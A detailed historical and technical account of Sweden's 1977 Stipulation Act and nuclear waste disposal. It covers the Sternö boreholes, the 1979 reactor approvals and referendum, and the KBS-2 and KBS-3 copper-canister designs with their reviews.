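The coalition parties could each interpret the Act in their own way until the Government had to decide on an application. In November 1977, before KBS had published its report, the Social Democratic newspaper *Arbetet* wrote that a move by the Moderate leader, Gösta Bohman, had brought a government crisis closer.

The three party leaders negotiated the terms of the decision in writing. Sven Romanus, the Minister of Justice and a career official who belonged to no party, gave the ministers his interpretation of the Act at a Government meeting. The leaders also had the option of a referendum, which, Sundqvist notes, the coalition had considered as a way out as early as its 1976 declaration.

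The compromise lasted only a few days. In Folkkampanjen's account, journalists at the press conference accused Fälldin of giving in again, as he had over Barsebäck 2, and he got tangled in his explanations. Bohman, relaxed and smiling, said that the new reactors were now 99 per cent ready to start, which was roughly true and therefore hard for Centre Party members to forgive. That evening members from all over the country turned on their leaders.

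Folkkampanjen also claims that the other two parties tricked the Centre. By its account, Anders Wijkman, a Moderate, and Carl Tham, a Liberal, secretly worked out the decision with Wivstad so that it would look like a refusal while giving KBS a condition it could meet. The campaign published this claim about a decade later, as part of an argument that the whole affair was a scandal, and the claim lacks independent confirmation. The outcome fits this account, since the decision left the companies with one task that they could carry out. It fits an ordinary compromise equally well, because requiring more drilling was an obvious middle way between parties that thought KBS-1 sufficient and a party that did not. Contact between ministers and KBS was not unusual, and the companies had presented the project to the energy minister in a series of meetings in November 1976. Hiding from a coalition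 partner who had drafted the terms would have been improper, but Fälldin had negotiated those terms himself and must have known what they required of the companies.

Fälldin resigned on 5 October, the date of the formal decision. The Liberals, led by Ola Ullsten, formed a government on their own that month. They had already judged that KBS-1 satisfied the Act, and would now decide the two applications once the companies had finished drilling.

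## Drilling at Sternö, the 1979 approval and the referendum

After the refusal of October 1978, the companies only had left to prove that Sweden had a large enough body of rock, 500 metres down, with the properties KBS had assumed in its safety analysis. KBS ordered nine boreholes from the Geological Survey of Sweden, according to Scherman (1979), who mapped the cores for the Survey. The Survey had to bring up the rock cores and measure how readily water escaped from each hole into the surrounding rock. It worked at Finnsjön and at Sternö, a peninsula south of Karlshamn where KBS had already drilled one hole for its first report. The argument that followed was mostly about Sternö.

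### The boreholes

In *Sternö study site. Scope of activities and main results*, a review for SKB, Ahlbom, Andersson and colleagues (1992) describe four new holes on the peninsula, between 500 and 575 metres deep. The drillers also extended the old hole from 500 metres to nearly 800. The other five of the nine holes were therefore at Finnsjön, unless the extension counted as one of the nine.

KBS had picked Sternö in 1976 largely because a power company owned the land, which saved time. It also had geological advice to look in that part of the coast, where builders digging storage caverns had found the gneiss dry and not much cracked. Geologists confirmed the choice with a few brief visits. A site chosen largely for its ownership is unlikely to be the best in the country, so decent results there would suggest that Sweden has better rock elsewhere. But the Government had asked about rock that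 had been measured, so Sternö itself still had to be good enough.

Geologists judged the cores partly by counting cracks. Ahlbom and colleagues give these figures for the five holes:

| Borehole | Depth reached (m) | Cracks per metre, whole core | Cracks per metre, 400–500 m along the core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ka 1 (the old hole, extended) | 785 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Ka 2 | 540 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Ka 3 | 575 | 0.53 | 0.24 |
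| Ka 4 | 540 | 2.87 | 6.50 |
| Ka 5 | 500 | 0.67 | 0.18 |

Between 400 and 500 metres along the core, Ka 1 had about one crack every ten metres and Ka 4 about one every 15 centimetres. Some of the rock in Ka 4 was crushed. KBS wanted to put the waste close to this depth.

Closed cracks matter much less than open ones, so the geologists also needed water tests. A crew seals off two or three metres of the hole, pumps water into that stretch, and measures how fast the rock takes it up. This gives the hydraulic conductivity, a measure of how easily water moves through the rock. The crews tested boreholes Ka 1, Ka 2, Ka 3 and Ka 5 this way from 250 metres down to the bottom, but ran out of time for Ka 4.

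According to a KBS progress report (1979), KBS wanted the final results in February, so the work was very rushed and some of the water measurements remained unfinished. Stray currents from the power station on the peninsula also disturbed the electrical instruments in boreholes Ka 4 and Ka 5, so the progress report left those readings out. Another KBS report (1979) interprets them and rates the bedrock as very high in quality, except for the granite in Ka 4, which had several heavily cracked zones with open cracks and a lot of water.

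Ka 4 was the only hole with bad rock near the planned depth, and the only one without a water test. Crews did not test it until the autumn of 1979, after the Inspectorate and the Government had made their decisions.

### The case for the rock

The companies submitted their supplementary report on 20 February 1979, less than five months after the refusal. They needed only a large enough block of good rock between the peninsula's fracture zones, which are bands of broken rock that carry most of the water. Four of the five cores supported their case, with few cracks at depth and long stretches of unbroken rock. Measurements also suggested that most of the cracks in the good rock were at least partly closed.

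Fracture zones mattered so much because, in KBS's model, they conducted water far better than ordinary rock. The modellers assumed a hydraulic conductivity of 10⁻¹¹ metres per second for ordinary rock below 300 metres, and 10⁻⁶ for fracture zones. The flow of water through a square metre of rock is the conductivity multiplied by the gradient, which is the slope that drives the water. With a gradient of 1 in 100, chosen here for illustration, ordinary rock lets through about 3 millilitres per square metre in a year, which agrees with the range of 2 to 16 millilitres that Ahlbom and colleagues derive from the model. A fracture zone with the same gradient lets through about 300 litres.

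The water moves faster than these volumes suggest, because it travels only through the connected cracks. The modellers assumed that these cracks made up one ten-thousandth of the rock. Dividing the flow by that fraction gives a speed of about 3 centimetres a year in ordinary rock, so water needs some 3,000 years to cover 100 metres. In a fracture zone with the same share of open space, it would cover 100 metres in under two weeks. A real zone probably has more open space, which would slow the water, but it would still move far faster than in ordinary rock.

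KBS's *Model calculations of groundwater conditions on Sternoe peninsula* (1979) gives flow times of 1,000 to 500,000 years for the area, except within 100 metres of a fracture zone. The amount of usable rock therefore depended on how many fracture zones there were and where they ran. Each additional zone would rule out the zone itself and the rock within 100 metres on either side.

KBS had little direct evidence about that. Its geologists had inferred six possible zones in and around the site, mainly from aerial photographs and maps, and had drilled into two. Ka 4 ran into one between 200 and 500 metres. Ka 3 crossed the other. Its core showed only two metres of cracked rock there, but the water tests suggested a conductive band some 50 metres wide, so the core alone could evidently be very misleading about a zone's width.

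### The Inspectorate's geologists

According to Folkkampanjen, the Inspectorate had to judge the new evidence but said it lacked geological expertise, and appointed a group of eight geologists to follow the drilling. Folkkampanjen says that seven of them concluded from the boreholes that the rock at Sternö was unsuitable.

Ahlbom and colleagues, who were writing for SKB and had no reason to exaggerate the opposition, confirm that the group "strongly objected" to the companies' conclusions. They do not give the seven-to-one count, for which Folkkampanjen is so far the only source. They also do not say whether the geologists thought the rock was bad or only that nobody had shown it to be good. The second position would have been much easier to defend, since there were only five holes and one had not been tested for water. It was also enough for the critics' case, because the Act put the burden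 of proof on the reactor owner.

The geologists' main technical objection was that KBS had missed several fracture zones, some of them nearly horizontal. Engineers can keep their tunnels away from a vertical zone, but a flat one may extend above or below the whole repository. KBS and its consultants accepted that one of the proposed zones, the Kolö zone, might exist. They rejected the others, mainly because they found no sign of them in the drill cores.

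That reply was sound for flat zones but weak for steep ones. A steep borehole will almost certainly cross a flat zone that extends under the site, but it can run alongside a vertical zone for 500 metres without touching it. Ahlbom and colleagues agree with KBS about the flat zones, and add that nobody found the salt water that such a zone would probably have trapped beneath it. They also think other large zones are unlikely, because four of the cores had few cracks. Yet they call the interpretation of the zones very uncertain, and expect that new drilling would change the positions of some and perhaps rule out others. They list the geologists' own maps among the material that SKB should use if it ever returned to Sternö.

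Their review is probably the fairest available guide to what the companies had shown by February 1979. The rock looked promising, and it may well have been good enough. But nobody had drilled into most of the suspected zones, built a three-dimensional model of the site, or studied how deep groundwater moved through the wider area. These were serious gaps because the companies were required to have *shown* that the rock existed. A few more months of work would have filled some of them.

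### The "political boreholes"

The best-known accusation is that the Inspectorate approved a part of Sternö where nobody had drilled. Folkkampanjen argues that KBS-1 required rock without cracks and every borehole had found some, so the board chose an area where the lack of boreholes meant no cracks had been observed. *Model or Muddle?* repeats the charge and says this is why people spoke of "political boreholes".

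The accusation is partly true, because the drillers found cracks in every hole, as the table shows. But it makes the results sound much worse than they were. Ka 1 had almost no cracks below 600 metres, and the cores from Ka 3 and Ka 5 were also good at depth.

Whether the approved block lay between the holes is harder to settle, because Ahlbom and colleagues map the five boreholes but do not mark the area that the Inspectorate accepted. Any approved area would have included some undrilled rock, since a repository covers a large area and each hole samples a column of rock only a few centimetres wide. Geologists routinely infer what lies between boreholes. The accusation is damaging only if the board avoided the drilled rock *because* the drilling had gone badly, and the only evidence for that is the critics' word. *Model or Muddle?* may also have taken the story from the campaign, in which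 case the two accounts are not independent.

The critics' account of the board's reasoning is also doubtful. *Model or Muddle?* says the authorities argued that crack-free rock existed because nobody had found cracks in one part of Sternö. But KBS's model of the peninsula included fracture zones, and the companies' case depended on avoiding them. The board's statement, which Folkkampanjen quotes, made an entirely different argument.

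### The board's vote

The Inspectorate's board voted on 27 March 1979, and a majority found that the application met the Act. The majority reasoned that the importance of the rock "must not be exaggerated", provided that the other barriers (the canister, the glass and the clay) worked satisfactorily. On this view, the rock did not have to be as good as the geologists wanted.

Folkkampanjen attributes the result to party politics. Most of the board were politicians, one from the Centre and five from parties that favoured nuclear power. That may have influenced the vote, but the Inspectorate had already found in May 1978, before the drilling started, that KBS-1 met the Act, so the board would have needed a reason to change its mind.

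The board's argument has some merit, because the Act required that storage be absolutely safe, and storage consists of all the barriers together. Rydberg and the American critic John Winchester had proposed a definition along those lines in 1978. As *Swedish Nuclear Waste Efforts* (Rydberg 1981) gives it, neither extreme events nor slow leaks from the repository should ever expose people to more radiation than the international dose limits allow. By that definition, rock is useful only for keeping doses down, and a strong canister could make up for mediocre rock.

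But the Government had asked only about the rock, not whether the whole system was safe. The board replied, in effect, that the formation mattered less than the question implied. That would have been reasonable advice in 1978, when the Government was deciding what to ask for. But it avoids the question of what the drilling showed, since a company could have given the same answer without drilling.

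It also weakens the reason for having several barriers. Suppose the canister and clay have a one in a hundred chance of failing early, and the rock has a one in a hundred chance of letting the waste through. If the two failures are unrelated, the chance of both is one in ten thousand. If the rock is not counted as a barrier, the chance of a release is one in a hundred. The board's proviso, that the other barriers work satisfactorily, excludes the case in which the rock would be needed.

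The failures are also related, because the canister and clay last longest where little water reaches them and the water contains no oxygen, and both conditions depend on the rock. KBS had poor information about the water at Sternö. Crews took samples from only two holes, at depths between 226 and 397 metres, with prototype instruments and no precautions against contamination from the drilling. Ahlbom and colleagues consider the samples unreliable. The iron in them suggests water without oxygen, but nobody measured this directly, and the analysis came out only in 1982.

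The board could have supported its argument properly by repeating KBS's dose calculation with worse rock. KBS had relied on the rock to hold back radioactive material when it predicted doses below natural radiation. If the doses had stayed acceptable with the conductivity of Ka 4, the geologists' objections would have mattered much less. The method already existed, since Johansson and Steen had recalculated the doses with other assumptions in 1978. Without such a calculation, the board's claim about the other barriers was a judgement that the geologists could not check.

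### The approval

The Liberal Government approved the applications on 20 June 1979. It found that KBS-1 met the Stipulation Act and required the companies to continue their research. Rydberg dates the approval and the permits to March, but Folkkampanjen also gives June, so Rydberg probably confused the Inspectorate's vote with the Government's decision.

The research condition fits awkwardly with the Act, which required the owner to have *shown* that storage was safe. If the proof was complete, the Act did not require more research, and if it was incomplete, the Government should have refused permission. The condition was sensible in practice, because nobody would bury any waste for forty years, and the companies did go on working. SKB had investigated 14 sites by 1986. But the Act's leverage came from the power to stop a reactor from being fuelled, and most of it disappeared once the fuel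 was in.

Even Folkkampanjen, which calls the affair a scandal, concedes that the Government did not, strictly speaking, break the law, since ministers had the right to decide what was safe. It objects that "completely safe" had become "safe enough". That description is fair, though the standard had been loosening since 1978, when the Government accepted a design that would eventually leak.

### Three Mile Island and the delay law

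On 28 March 1979, the day after the board's vote, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its cooling and part of its core melted. Although the accident had nothing to do with waste, it changed the Swedish debate within weeks. The Social Democrats, who had built the reactor programme and opposed a referendum, agreed to hold one.

Parliament also passed what Rydberg calls a "time-for-consideration" law, which barred the companies from fuelling any new reactor until after the referendum. The law covered reactors that already had permission, so Ringhals 3 and Forsmark 1 had to wait even though their owners had satisfied the Stipulation Act.

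The timing was unlucky for the companies. If the Government had accepted KBS-1 in October 1978, both reactors could have been fuelled before the accident. Instead, the winter's drilling, which the board then treated as fairly unimportant, took up the time in which they might have started. For the opponents, the Act had achieved something, because it kept the reactors empty long enough for the public to have a say.

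### The referendum of March 1980

Rydberg describes the campaign as exceptionally intense and bitter. The ballot offered three options, two of which allowed up to twelve reactors to run for their working lives. Together they won 58 per cent. The third option, to stop the new reactors and close the existing ones within ten years, won 39 per cent, and 3 per cent of the ballots were blank.

*Model or Muddle?* calls the referendum politically manipulated because voters had no plain choice between yes and no. The complaint is partly justified, since both options that accepted more reactors also mentioned eventually phasing them out. Rydberg himself reports that about two-thirds of voters supported making nuclear power "a parenthesis" in Swedish history. After the referendum, Parliament allowed twelve reactors, which ended the plan for a thirteenth, and decided to close them all by 2010.

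The referendum result was clear enough on the narrower question of whether to fuel the waiting reactors. The coalition had tried to settle that question through a test of waste disposal, but the voters settled it without having to judge whether the rock at Sternö was suitable.

### When the reactors started

Six reactors were running at the time of the referendum, and three more were ready for fuel. All nine were operating by September 1981, when they supplied 35 per cent of Swedish electricity. The other three followed over the next few years:

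| Reactor | Start planned in 1976 | First fuel | Waste report behind the permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ringhals 3 | 1977/78 | After the referendum; running by September 1981 | KBS-1 |
| Forsmark 1 | 1978 | After the referendum; running by September 1981 | KBS-1 |
| Forsmark 2 | 1980 | After the referendum; running by September 1981 | KBS-1 |
| Ringhals 4 | 1979 | After September 1981; expected to be ready in 1982 | KBS-1 |
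| Forsmark 3 | 1982/83 | After permission in June 1984 | KBS-3 |
| Oskarshamn 3 | 1982/83 | After permission in June 1984 | KBS-3 |

The last column follows Folkkampanjen. In 1981 Rydberg expected the owners of all three remaining reactors to rely on KBS-2, but Ringhals 4 got its permission based on KBS-1. The drilling at Sternö therefore supported permission for four reactors, although the argument in 1979 had been about two.

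### What the delay cost

There is no reliable figure for the cost of the delay. The closest is Rydberg's estimate that each week of delay cost the companies 1 to 2 million dollars, but he does not explain how he arrived at it. The estimate is for December 1976, when he says two finished reactors stood idle. According to the Aka Committee's timetable, only Barsebäck 2 was ready by then, so the estimate may be too high for that date or may include a reactor that was still some months from completion.

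At one to two million dollars a week, the 37 weeks between the refusal in October 1978 and the approval in June 1979 would have cost roughly 37 to 74 million dollars for Ringhals 3 and Forsmark 1. The wait for the referendum added about nine months and a similar cost, but that delay resulted from Three Mile Island and the delay law rather than the Stipulation Act. These estimates ignore inflation, the price of replacement electricity, and the possibility that the reactors weren't ready for the whole period.

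Even so, Rydberg's figures help to explain the February deadline. By his figures, 8 to 15 weeks of delay would have cost about 15 million dollars, as much as both KBS reports together. Finishing the water tests in Ka 4 would have cost very little in drilling but a good deal in lost electricity. Rydberg, who had worked on the project for both the industry and the Government, writes that the companies also wanted to show that the waste problem could be solved, before most of the public decided that it never would be.

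## KBS-2: direct disposal of spent fuel and its foreign review

KBS finished its second report, KBS-2, on 28 June 1978, three months before the coalition refused the first applications. The report covered direct disposal, the Stipulation Act's other route. The utilities had assigned KBS both routes from the start. According to Rydberg, the designers wanted facilities that would suit either route, so that politicians could choose between them later.

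### Why the utilities prepared both routes

Relying on reprocessing was risky because the Cogema contract covered only a small part of the planned reactors' fuel and the United States was turning against the technology. In April 1977, the month the Swedish parliament passed the Act, President Carter indefinitely deferred American commercial reprocessing because separated plutonium can be used in bombs. The decision did not close the French plants, but it made reprocessing, already short of capacity, look less dependable.

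Direct disposal also appeared cheaper, though the evidence is little more than the Aka Committee's rough estimate that it would cost less to build. The difference mattered more to the companies from July 1981, when a new law made them responsible for all their waste. The law had them set aside 1 öre per kilowatt-hour, when electricity cost about 12 öre. But the Energy Technology Center at Chalmers, a technical university in Gothenburg, reviewed KBS-2 and called it inherently inferior to storing reprocessing waste, partly on economic grounds.

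The companies could also postpone choosing between reprocessing and direct disposal. Both routes needed a large pool for spent fuel, and the Government licensed SKBF to build one near the Oskarshamn reactors. It would open in 1985 with room for 3,000 tonnes, about ten years of fuel from the full programme. In September 1981 SKBF was still planning a store for vitrified waste returning from France, and direct disposal became Swedish policy only in 1982. The pool probably made this gradual shift easier, because fuel could stay there while reprocessing became less attractive.

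### What changed in the design

KBS-2 kept the general plan of KBS-1, with tunnels 500 metres down in granite or gneiss and a row of holes in the tunnel floor for the canisters. Nearly everything inside the holes was different:

| | KBS-1 | KBS-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of one canister | Glass holding the waste from 1 tonne of fuel | About 1.3 tonnes of fuel, as rods |
| Storage before burial | 10 years in pools, then 30 years as glass in air-cooled vaults | 40 years in pools |
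| Canister | 100 mm of lead inside 6 mm of titanium | 200 mm of copper, with lead between the rods |
| Weight of a full canister | 3.9 tonnes | 20 tonnes |
| Material around the canister | Sand with 10 per cent bentonite clay, 20 cm thick | Blocks of pure, compacted bentonite, 40 cm thick |
| First canister failure assumed in the safety analysis | After 1,000 years | After 100,000 years |

KBS probably made the canister heavier mainly because of plutonium. By KBS's figures, reprocessing would leave about 40 grams of it in each cylinder of glass. A canister of spent fuel would hold between 9 and 14 kilograms, because none would have been removed. A canister that lasts 1,000 years would outlast the strontium and caesium but not the plutonium. KBS chose copper because it expected copper to resist corrosion better than lead and titanium. The thick wall also absorbs radiation, which makes the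 canister easier to handle and keeps the radiation from splitting the surrounding water into oxygen and hydrogen.

Lead between the rods would stop the canister from buckling under a pressure of about 100 atmospheres. The operator would heat the loaded canister to about 400 °C in a vacuum furnace, pump in molten lead, and weld on three lids, checking each weld for leaks with helium. KBS conceded that nobody had made anything so large out of copper, but thought existing methods would work.

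Bentonite, a clay formed from volcanic ash, swells when wet. Compacted blocks of it would press against the canister and the rock, close the gaps between them, and let the rock shift by a few centimetres without breaking the canister. Water could hardly flow through such tight clay, so dissolved substances could move through it only by diffusion, which is very slow. In the tunnels above, KBS kept a cheaper mixture of sand and bentonite.

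Storing the fuel in the pool for 40 years would let it cool enough that the canister's surface would never get hotter than about 77 °C, which would slow corrosion. KBS said the storage period could be longer or shorter, depending mainly on cost and engineering.

### How copper could last

KBS based its estimate of the canister's lifetime on the Swedish Corrosion Institute's *Copper as canister material for unprocessed nuclear waste* (1978), the work of a group of ten specialists under Einar Mattsson. KBS told the group what to assume about the rock, the water and the clay, and the group's task did not include judging whether those assumptions were correct.

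The group started from the premise that only a trace of copper dissolves in pure water without oxygen, which some researchers have disputed since 2007. Serious corrosion would therefore need another substance to react with the copper, so the group considered those that might be present 500 metres down. Sulphate and nitrate could attack copper in theory, but so slowly that the group ignored them, leaving oxygen and sulphide.

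Most of the oxygen would come from air trapped in the bentonite clay and the tunnels during construction. Deep groundwater contains almost none. The groundwater does contain sulphide, and bacteria can make more from sulphate if they have organic matter to live on. To limit this, KBS planned to bake the bentonite at 425 °C for 15 hours, which removes most of its sulphide and organic matter.

The group did not need to know how fast copper reacts with oxygen or sulphide. One molecule of oxygen can corrode four atoms of copper at most, and then it is used up, so the total damage depends on how much oxygen and sulphide can reach the canister. Since these substances would have to diffuse through the clay from water that barely moves, the supply would be small. The group calculated the largest amounts of copper that one canister could lose, and the deepest pits that could form:

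| Years after burial | Copper lost to oxygen (kg) | Copper lost to sulphide (kg) | Deepest pit (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| 100,000 | 2.7 | 10.4 | 13 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.3 | 55.4 | 60 |

After a million years, the canister would have lost about 60 kilograms of its 15.5 tonnes. But copper rarely corrodes evenly, and a single deep pit could let water in. The group therefore calculated the average depth of corrosion near the top of the canister, where sulphide from the tunnel would arrive, and multiplied it by 25, the highest ratio of deepest to average corrosion in a 14-year American trial of copper buried in soil. Applying that ratio to a million years is a very long extrapolation, although the group had some reason to think that pits widen rather than deepen over time.

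The pit depths also assume that an iron phosphate in the tunnel filling would use up the oxygen in the trapped air within a year or two. The tunnel above each hole could hold 25 cubic metres of air, with enough oxygen to corrode about 60 kilograms of copper, as much as all other causes would corrode in a million years. If the phosphate failed and all that oxygen reached the top tenth of the canister, then by the group's method the deepest pits would go nearly all the way through the 200-millimetre wall. This worst case is far-fetched, because minerals in the clay and rock would absorb some of the oxygen, and KBS also suggested placing a copper plate above the canister to help block it. But it shows that the canister's long lifetime depended on careful backfilling as well as on the copper.

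Nine of the group's ten members concluded that a canister lifetime of hundreds of thousands of years was realistic. The tenth, Gösta Wranglén, a professor at the Royal Institute of Technology, submitted a separate statement. In its summary, KBS expected a lifetime of more than a million years, but its safety analysis assumed, more cautiously, that the first canisters would fail after 100,000 years.

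### The calculated doses

In its main case, KBS assumed that the canisters would fail one after another between 100,000 and 500,000 years after burial, and that the fuel would take another 500,000 years to dissolve. Groundwater would take 3,000 years to reach the surface. KBS then calculated the dose, in the old unit of millirems, to people who took all their water from a deep well nearby. Natural radiation in Sweden is 70 to 140 millirems a year.

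Up to a million years after burial, the well would add about 0.5 millirems a year, nearly all from iodine-129, which neither clay nor rock holds back. The highest dose, 11 millirems a year, would come after 70 million years, from radium that forms as the uranium decays. By then the repository would resemble a store of unused uranium. In a pessimistic case, with water reaching the surface in 400 years and rock that held back much less, the dose would peak at 70 millirems a year after about a million years. The international limit for people exposed over many years was 100 millirems a year.

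By Rydberg's account, the pessimistic case assumed groundwater containing oxygen, which makes several radioactive elements move faster, but kept the canister lifetime KBS had calculated for water almost without oxygen. This makes the case less pessimistic than it looks, though the difference may be small. KBS expected about a litre of water a year to reach each canister, and even if that water were saturated with oxygen, it could corrode only about 80 kilograms of copper in a million years. Still, KBS could have shown that the difference was small by running the case with a shorter canister life.

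KBS argued that the design was "absolutely safe" by dividing the future into three periods. For several thousand years, it said, nearly all the canisters would be intact, so the repository would be absolutely safe on any definition. From then until several hundred thousand years after burial, KBS saw no chance that anything would reach living things. This contradicts its own main case, in which iodine reaches the well after 100,000 years. For the last period, KBS held that it was unreasonable to judge a repository by present-day standards, and that its effect would in any case be small beside natural radiation. The comparison with natural radiation is a good argument, but the Act's standard had no end date.

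### The American review

The Swedish government invited comments on KBS-2 at home and abroad, and the US National Research Council, the working arm of the National Academy of Sciences, agreed to review it. A subcommittee wrote the council's *A Review of the Swedish KBS-II Plan for Disposal of Spent Nuclear Fuel* (1980). The subcommittee agreed that the available data supported KBS's conclusion that radioactive material would not escape "at unacceptable rates", provided that the construction was well engineered and the site was suitable. This was a looser test than absolute safety, so the subcommittee's conclusion was not a finding that KBS-2 met the Act.

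The subcommittee was most confident about the canister. It thought experiment and theory had shown that the copper would survive hundreds of thousands of years, and probably more than a million. It found the evidence for the bentonite fairly convincing. Questions about the rock had delayed KBS-1, and here the subcommittee wrote that the existence of a suitable site was "reasonably assured", though "not conclusively demonstrated". It discounted doubts about the bedrock's stability from what it called "a very few" Swedish geologists.

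The subcommittee's main reservation concerned the seals. The builders would have to plug every shaft, tunnel and borehole so that water could not take a short cut through them. The subcommittee called this the weakest part of the plan, although it found the evidence fairly convincing here too. The seals may also matter for corrosion, since by the Corrosion Institute's figures more than a third of the sulphide damage over a million years would come through the tunnel. In its 1984 review of the successor design, KBS-3, published by the National Academies Press, the Council wrote that further studies had abundantly confirmed the canister results, but that assurance about the bentonite was still "somewhat less complete".

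According to the review's abstract, the strength of the copper and clay means that the rock, which is harder to check, does not have to be as good as in other disposal plans. The Inspectorate's board had argued much the same about Sternö, but the argument is much better for KBS-2, because the board was judging a canister that KBS assumed would last only 1,000 years. The copper still needs rock that keeps the water slow-moving and low in oxygen and sulphide.

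### Other reviewers, and the missing critics

Rydberg summarises several other reviews. He wrote at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, which was one of the reviewers, so his selection may lean towards approval, but the objections he reports are substantial.

The United States Geological Survey thought that KBS-2 satisfied the Act, but worried that people in the future would dig up the repository for its metal. Its 7,000 canisters would contain over 100,000 tonnes of copper, which KBS had overlooked when it argued that nobody would have a reason to mine there because the surrounding rock contained no valuable minerals. The US Environmental Protection Agency shared this worry and wanted a more thorough study of what would happen if somebody did break in. Livermore called the design "exceedingly safe", but thought that lead from the canisters could eventually poison more people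 than the radiation. It recommended reprocessing and a ceramic canister instead.

Folkkampanjen claims that the reviews were favourable because many of the most forceful critics were left off the list of reviewers. By its count, 23 foreign authorities commented on KBS-1 and only six on KBS-2. Rydberg gives 12 international reviewers and 22 Swedish ones, and names eight of the international ones. Two of the eight, the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Nuclear Energy Agency, are intergovernmental bodies, so the campaign may have reached six by counting only the national institutions on a list like his. The number of foreign reviewers did fall, but probably by about half rather than three-quarters.

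The harshest critics may have been removed on purpose, as the campaign claims, but there is much less evidence for this. The campaign names none of the missing reviewers, and the question cannot be settled without comparing the two complete lists. The Geological Survey repeated its concerns about KBS-1 when it reviewed KBS-2. But of the eight reviewers Rydberg names, all except the National Academy of Sciences are official bodies or government laboratories, and several promoted nuclear power. Some critics may have declined to review KBS-2, or the Government may have wanted fewer replies because no reactor was waiting on the report.

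### A report without an application

KBS-2 never supported an application, because the first four of the waiting reactors got their permission through KBS-1. The Inspectorate's board did not vote on whether KBS-2 met the Act, and no Government had to decide. A reviewer could call the seals the weakest part of the plan without delaying the fuelling of a reactor, and KBS could reply without having to satisfy anyone by a deadline.

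The lack of a decision made the review calmer but less public. The Government had published the foreign comments on KBS-1 in 1978, but those on KBS-2 were still in an unpublished report three years later. According to its annual report, KBS spent much of 1980 studying and answering them. In 1981 it was considering whether to publish its final reply or wait until early 1983, when the owners of the last two reactors would need a report to show the Government. Waiting would also give time for more results. Rydberg expected publication of the reply to cause more public debate.

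Reviewers of both reports had generally found the canister and clay better proven than the rock, so KBS put most of its research effort into the rock. It planned to collect data from 10 to 12 sites over five years, then study a few of them for another five, which was much slower than the rushed drilling at Sternö.

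## KBS-3 and the end of the Stipulation Act

The Stipulation Act required reactor owners to produce evidence of safe waste disposal only before a reactor started. While KBS was preparing its answer to the reviewers of KBS-2, parliament passed a financing law that made owners pay towards managing the waste for as long as the reactor ran. The law came into force on 1 July 1981.

### The waste fund

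The owners had to pay a fee on each kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity into a fund under state control. A new authority, the National Board for Spent Nuclear Fuel, proposed the fee to the Government, and the owners recovered it from their customers. According to *Sweden*, a 1986 overview by Larsson, Andersson and Wingefors of the Inspectorate's staff, the fund had to cover the present and future handling of spent fuel and high-level waste, and the dismantling of the reactors. Persson puts the output of the ten reactors running in 2013 at 65 billion kilowatt-hours a year. At that output, the 1981 fee of 1 öre per kilowatt-hour would raise 650 million kronor a year.

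Under the Stipulation Act, the state had relied on a prediction that somebody would be able to store the waste safely in 2020 or later. But a company that was right about the method might no longer exist by then, or might have run out of money. The fund reduced that risk by collecting money while the reactors were still earning. It could also pay for a different repository if KBS's design turned out to be wrong. But the fund was not evidence that any design was safe, and the right fee depended on the cost of a repository that nobody had yet built.

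According to Cramér and colleagues, the law also ended an owner's duty to pay when its reactor closed, until a reform in 2007 changed this. If a reactor closed early, the fund might have been short, and the state, which has ultimate responsibility for the waste, would have had to pay the rest. Goldstick (1988), in *Nuclear Waste in Sweden*, a booklet from Folkkampanjen, argues that the laws on paying for waste protect the companies more than they guide them. The rule on closed reactors supports that complaint, but the law still improved on the early 1970s, when, according to the booklet, nobody had planned how to pay for the waste.

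The owners now had to pay for the necessary research too. The state's council for radioactive waste, which had funded the longer-term studies, closed on 30 June 1981, the day before the law came into force.

### What KBS-3 added

The KBS-3 report appeared in May 1983. The owners of the last two reactors, Forsmark 3 and Oskarshamn 3, needed a report to support their applications, and they chose direct disposal. By then this was the obvious choice, because Swedish companies had arranged reprocessing for only about 10 per cent of the fuel the programme would discharge by 2010, even after further contracts with Cogema, according to Larsson and colleagues. But it was also technically harder. Birgitta Dahl, the minister who presented the new nuclear bill that year, told parliament that a store for spent fuel would probably have to last longer than one for reprocessing waste.

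KBS-3 kept the copper canisters, bentonite and tunnel layout of KBS-2. The most visible change was that the canisters' copper walls were halved in thickness, from 200 to 100 millimetres. This still exceeded the depth of the deepest pits that the Corrosion Institute had calculated for a million years, but it left a smaller margin for mistakes in filling the tunnels. In the far-fetched worst case, corrosion from trapped air would nearly have pierced the old wall and would easily pierce the new one.

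The report's main advance was its evidence about rock. KBS had studied four new areas, Fjällveden, Gideå, Kamlunge and Svartboberget, in some detail, so the case no longer depended on a few boreholes on one peninsula. Larsson and colleagues write that KBS-3 also drew on much more recent laboratory and theoretical work than the earlier reports. For the critics of 1979, the new sites mattered more than the canister. If one area proved unsuitable, the companies could point to others, whereas a single bad fracture zone at Sternö might have ruined the argument.

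### The review of 1983–84

The Government sent the applications to 20 Swedish bodies, mostly universities and other scientific institutions, and to eight foreign expert organisations. By Rydberg's count for KBS-2, the foreign review had shrunk with each report. This may only be because the method was becoming familiar, but outsiders also had fewer chances to find a fault.

Larsson and colleagues describe the response as positive. They say the most comprehensive comments came from the Inspectorate, where all three worked, so they were not detached observers. The US National Research Council's review was also favourable.

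The Inspectorate commented more fully on the companies' plans for further research, listing hydrological, geological, thermal, mechanical and chemical questions they would have to answer before they could prove that a chosen site met the safety requirements. The most important was how groundwater and radioactive material move through cracked rock, which had also been at the centre of the dispute over Sternö. The Inspectorate also wanted more work on how different effects influence each other. For example, a warm canister heats the rock and makes it expand, closing some cracks and opening others. This changes the flow of water, which a calculation that treats heat and water separately would miss.

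The Inspectorate was also unsure about the computer models behind the dose calculations. It believed that models predicting how radioactive material and groundwater move through rock needed systematic testing against observations, and it started two international projects, INTRACOIN and HYDROCOIN, to check them. By 1986 it had also decided to do a complete safety analysis of the companies' concept. It had not done one before the last two reactors received their permits, so in 1984 it could criticise the companies' calculation in detail but had no full calculation of its own to compare with it.

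### The new standard

By the time the Government decided, the Stipulation Act no longer applied. The Act on Nuclear Activities of 1984 replaced both it and the Atomic Energy Act of 1956. Section 6 still required a special permit before an owner could load a new reactor for the first time, but the conditions had changed:

| | Stipulation Act, direct disposal (1977) | Act on Nuclear Activities (1984) |
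|---|---|---|
| What the owner must have shown | "how and where" final storage can take place | that "there is a method" for handling and final storage |
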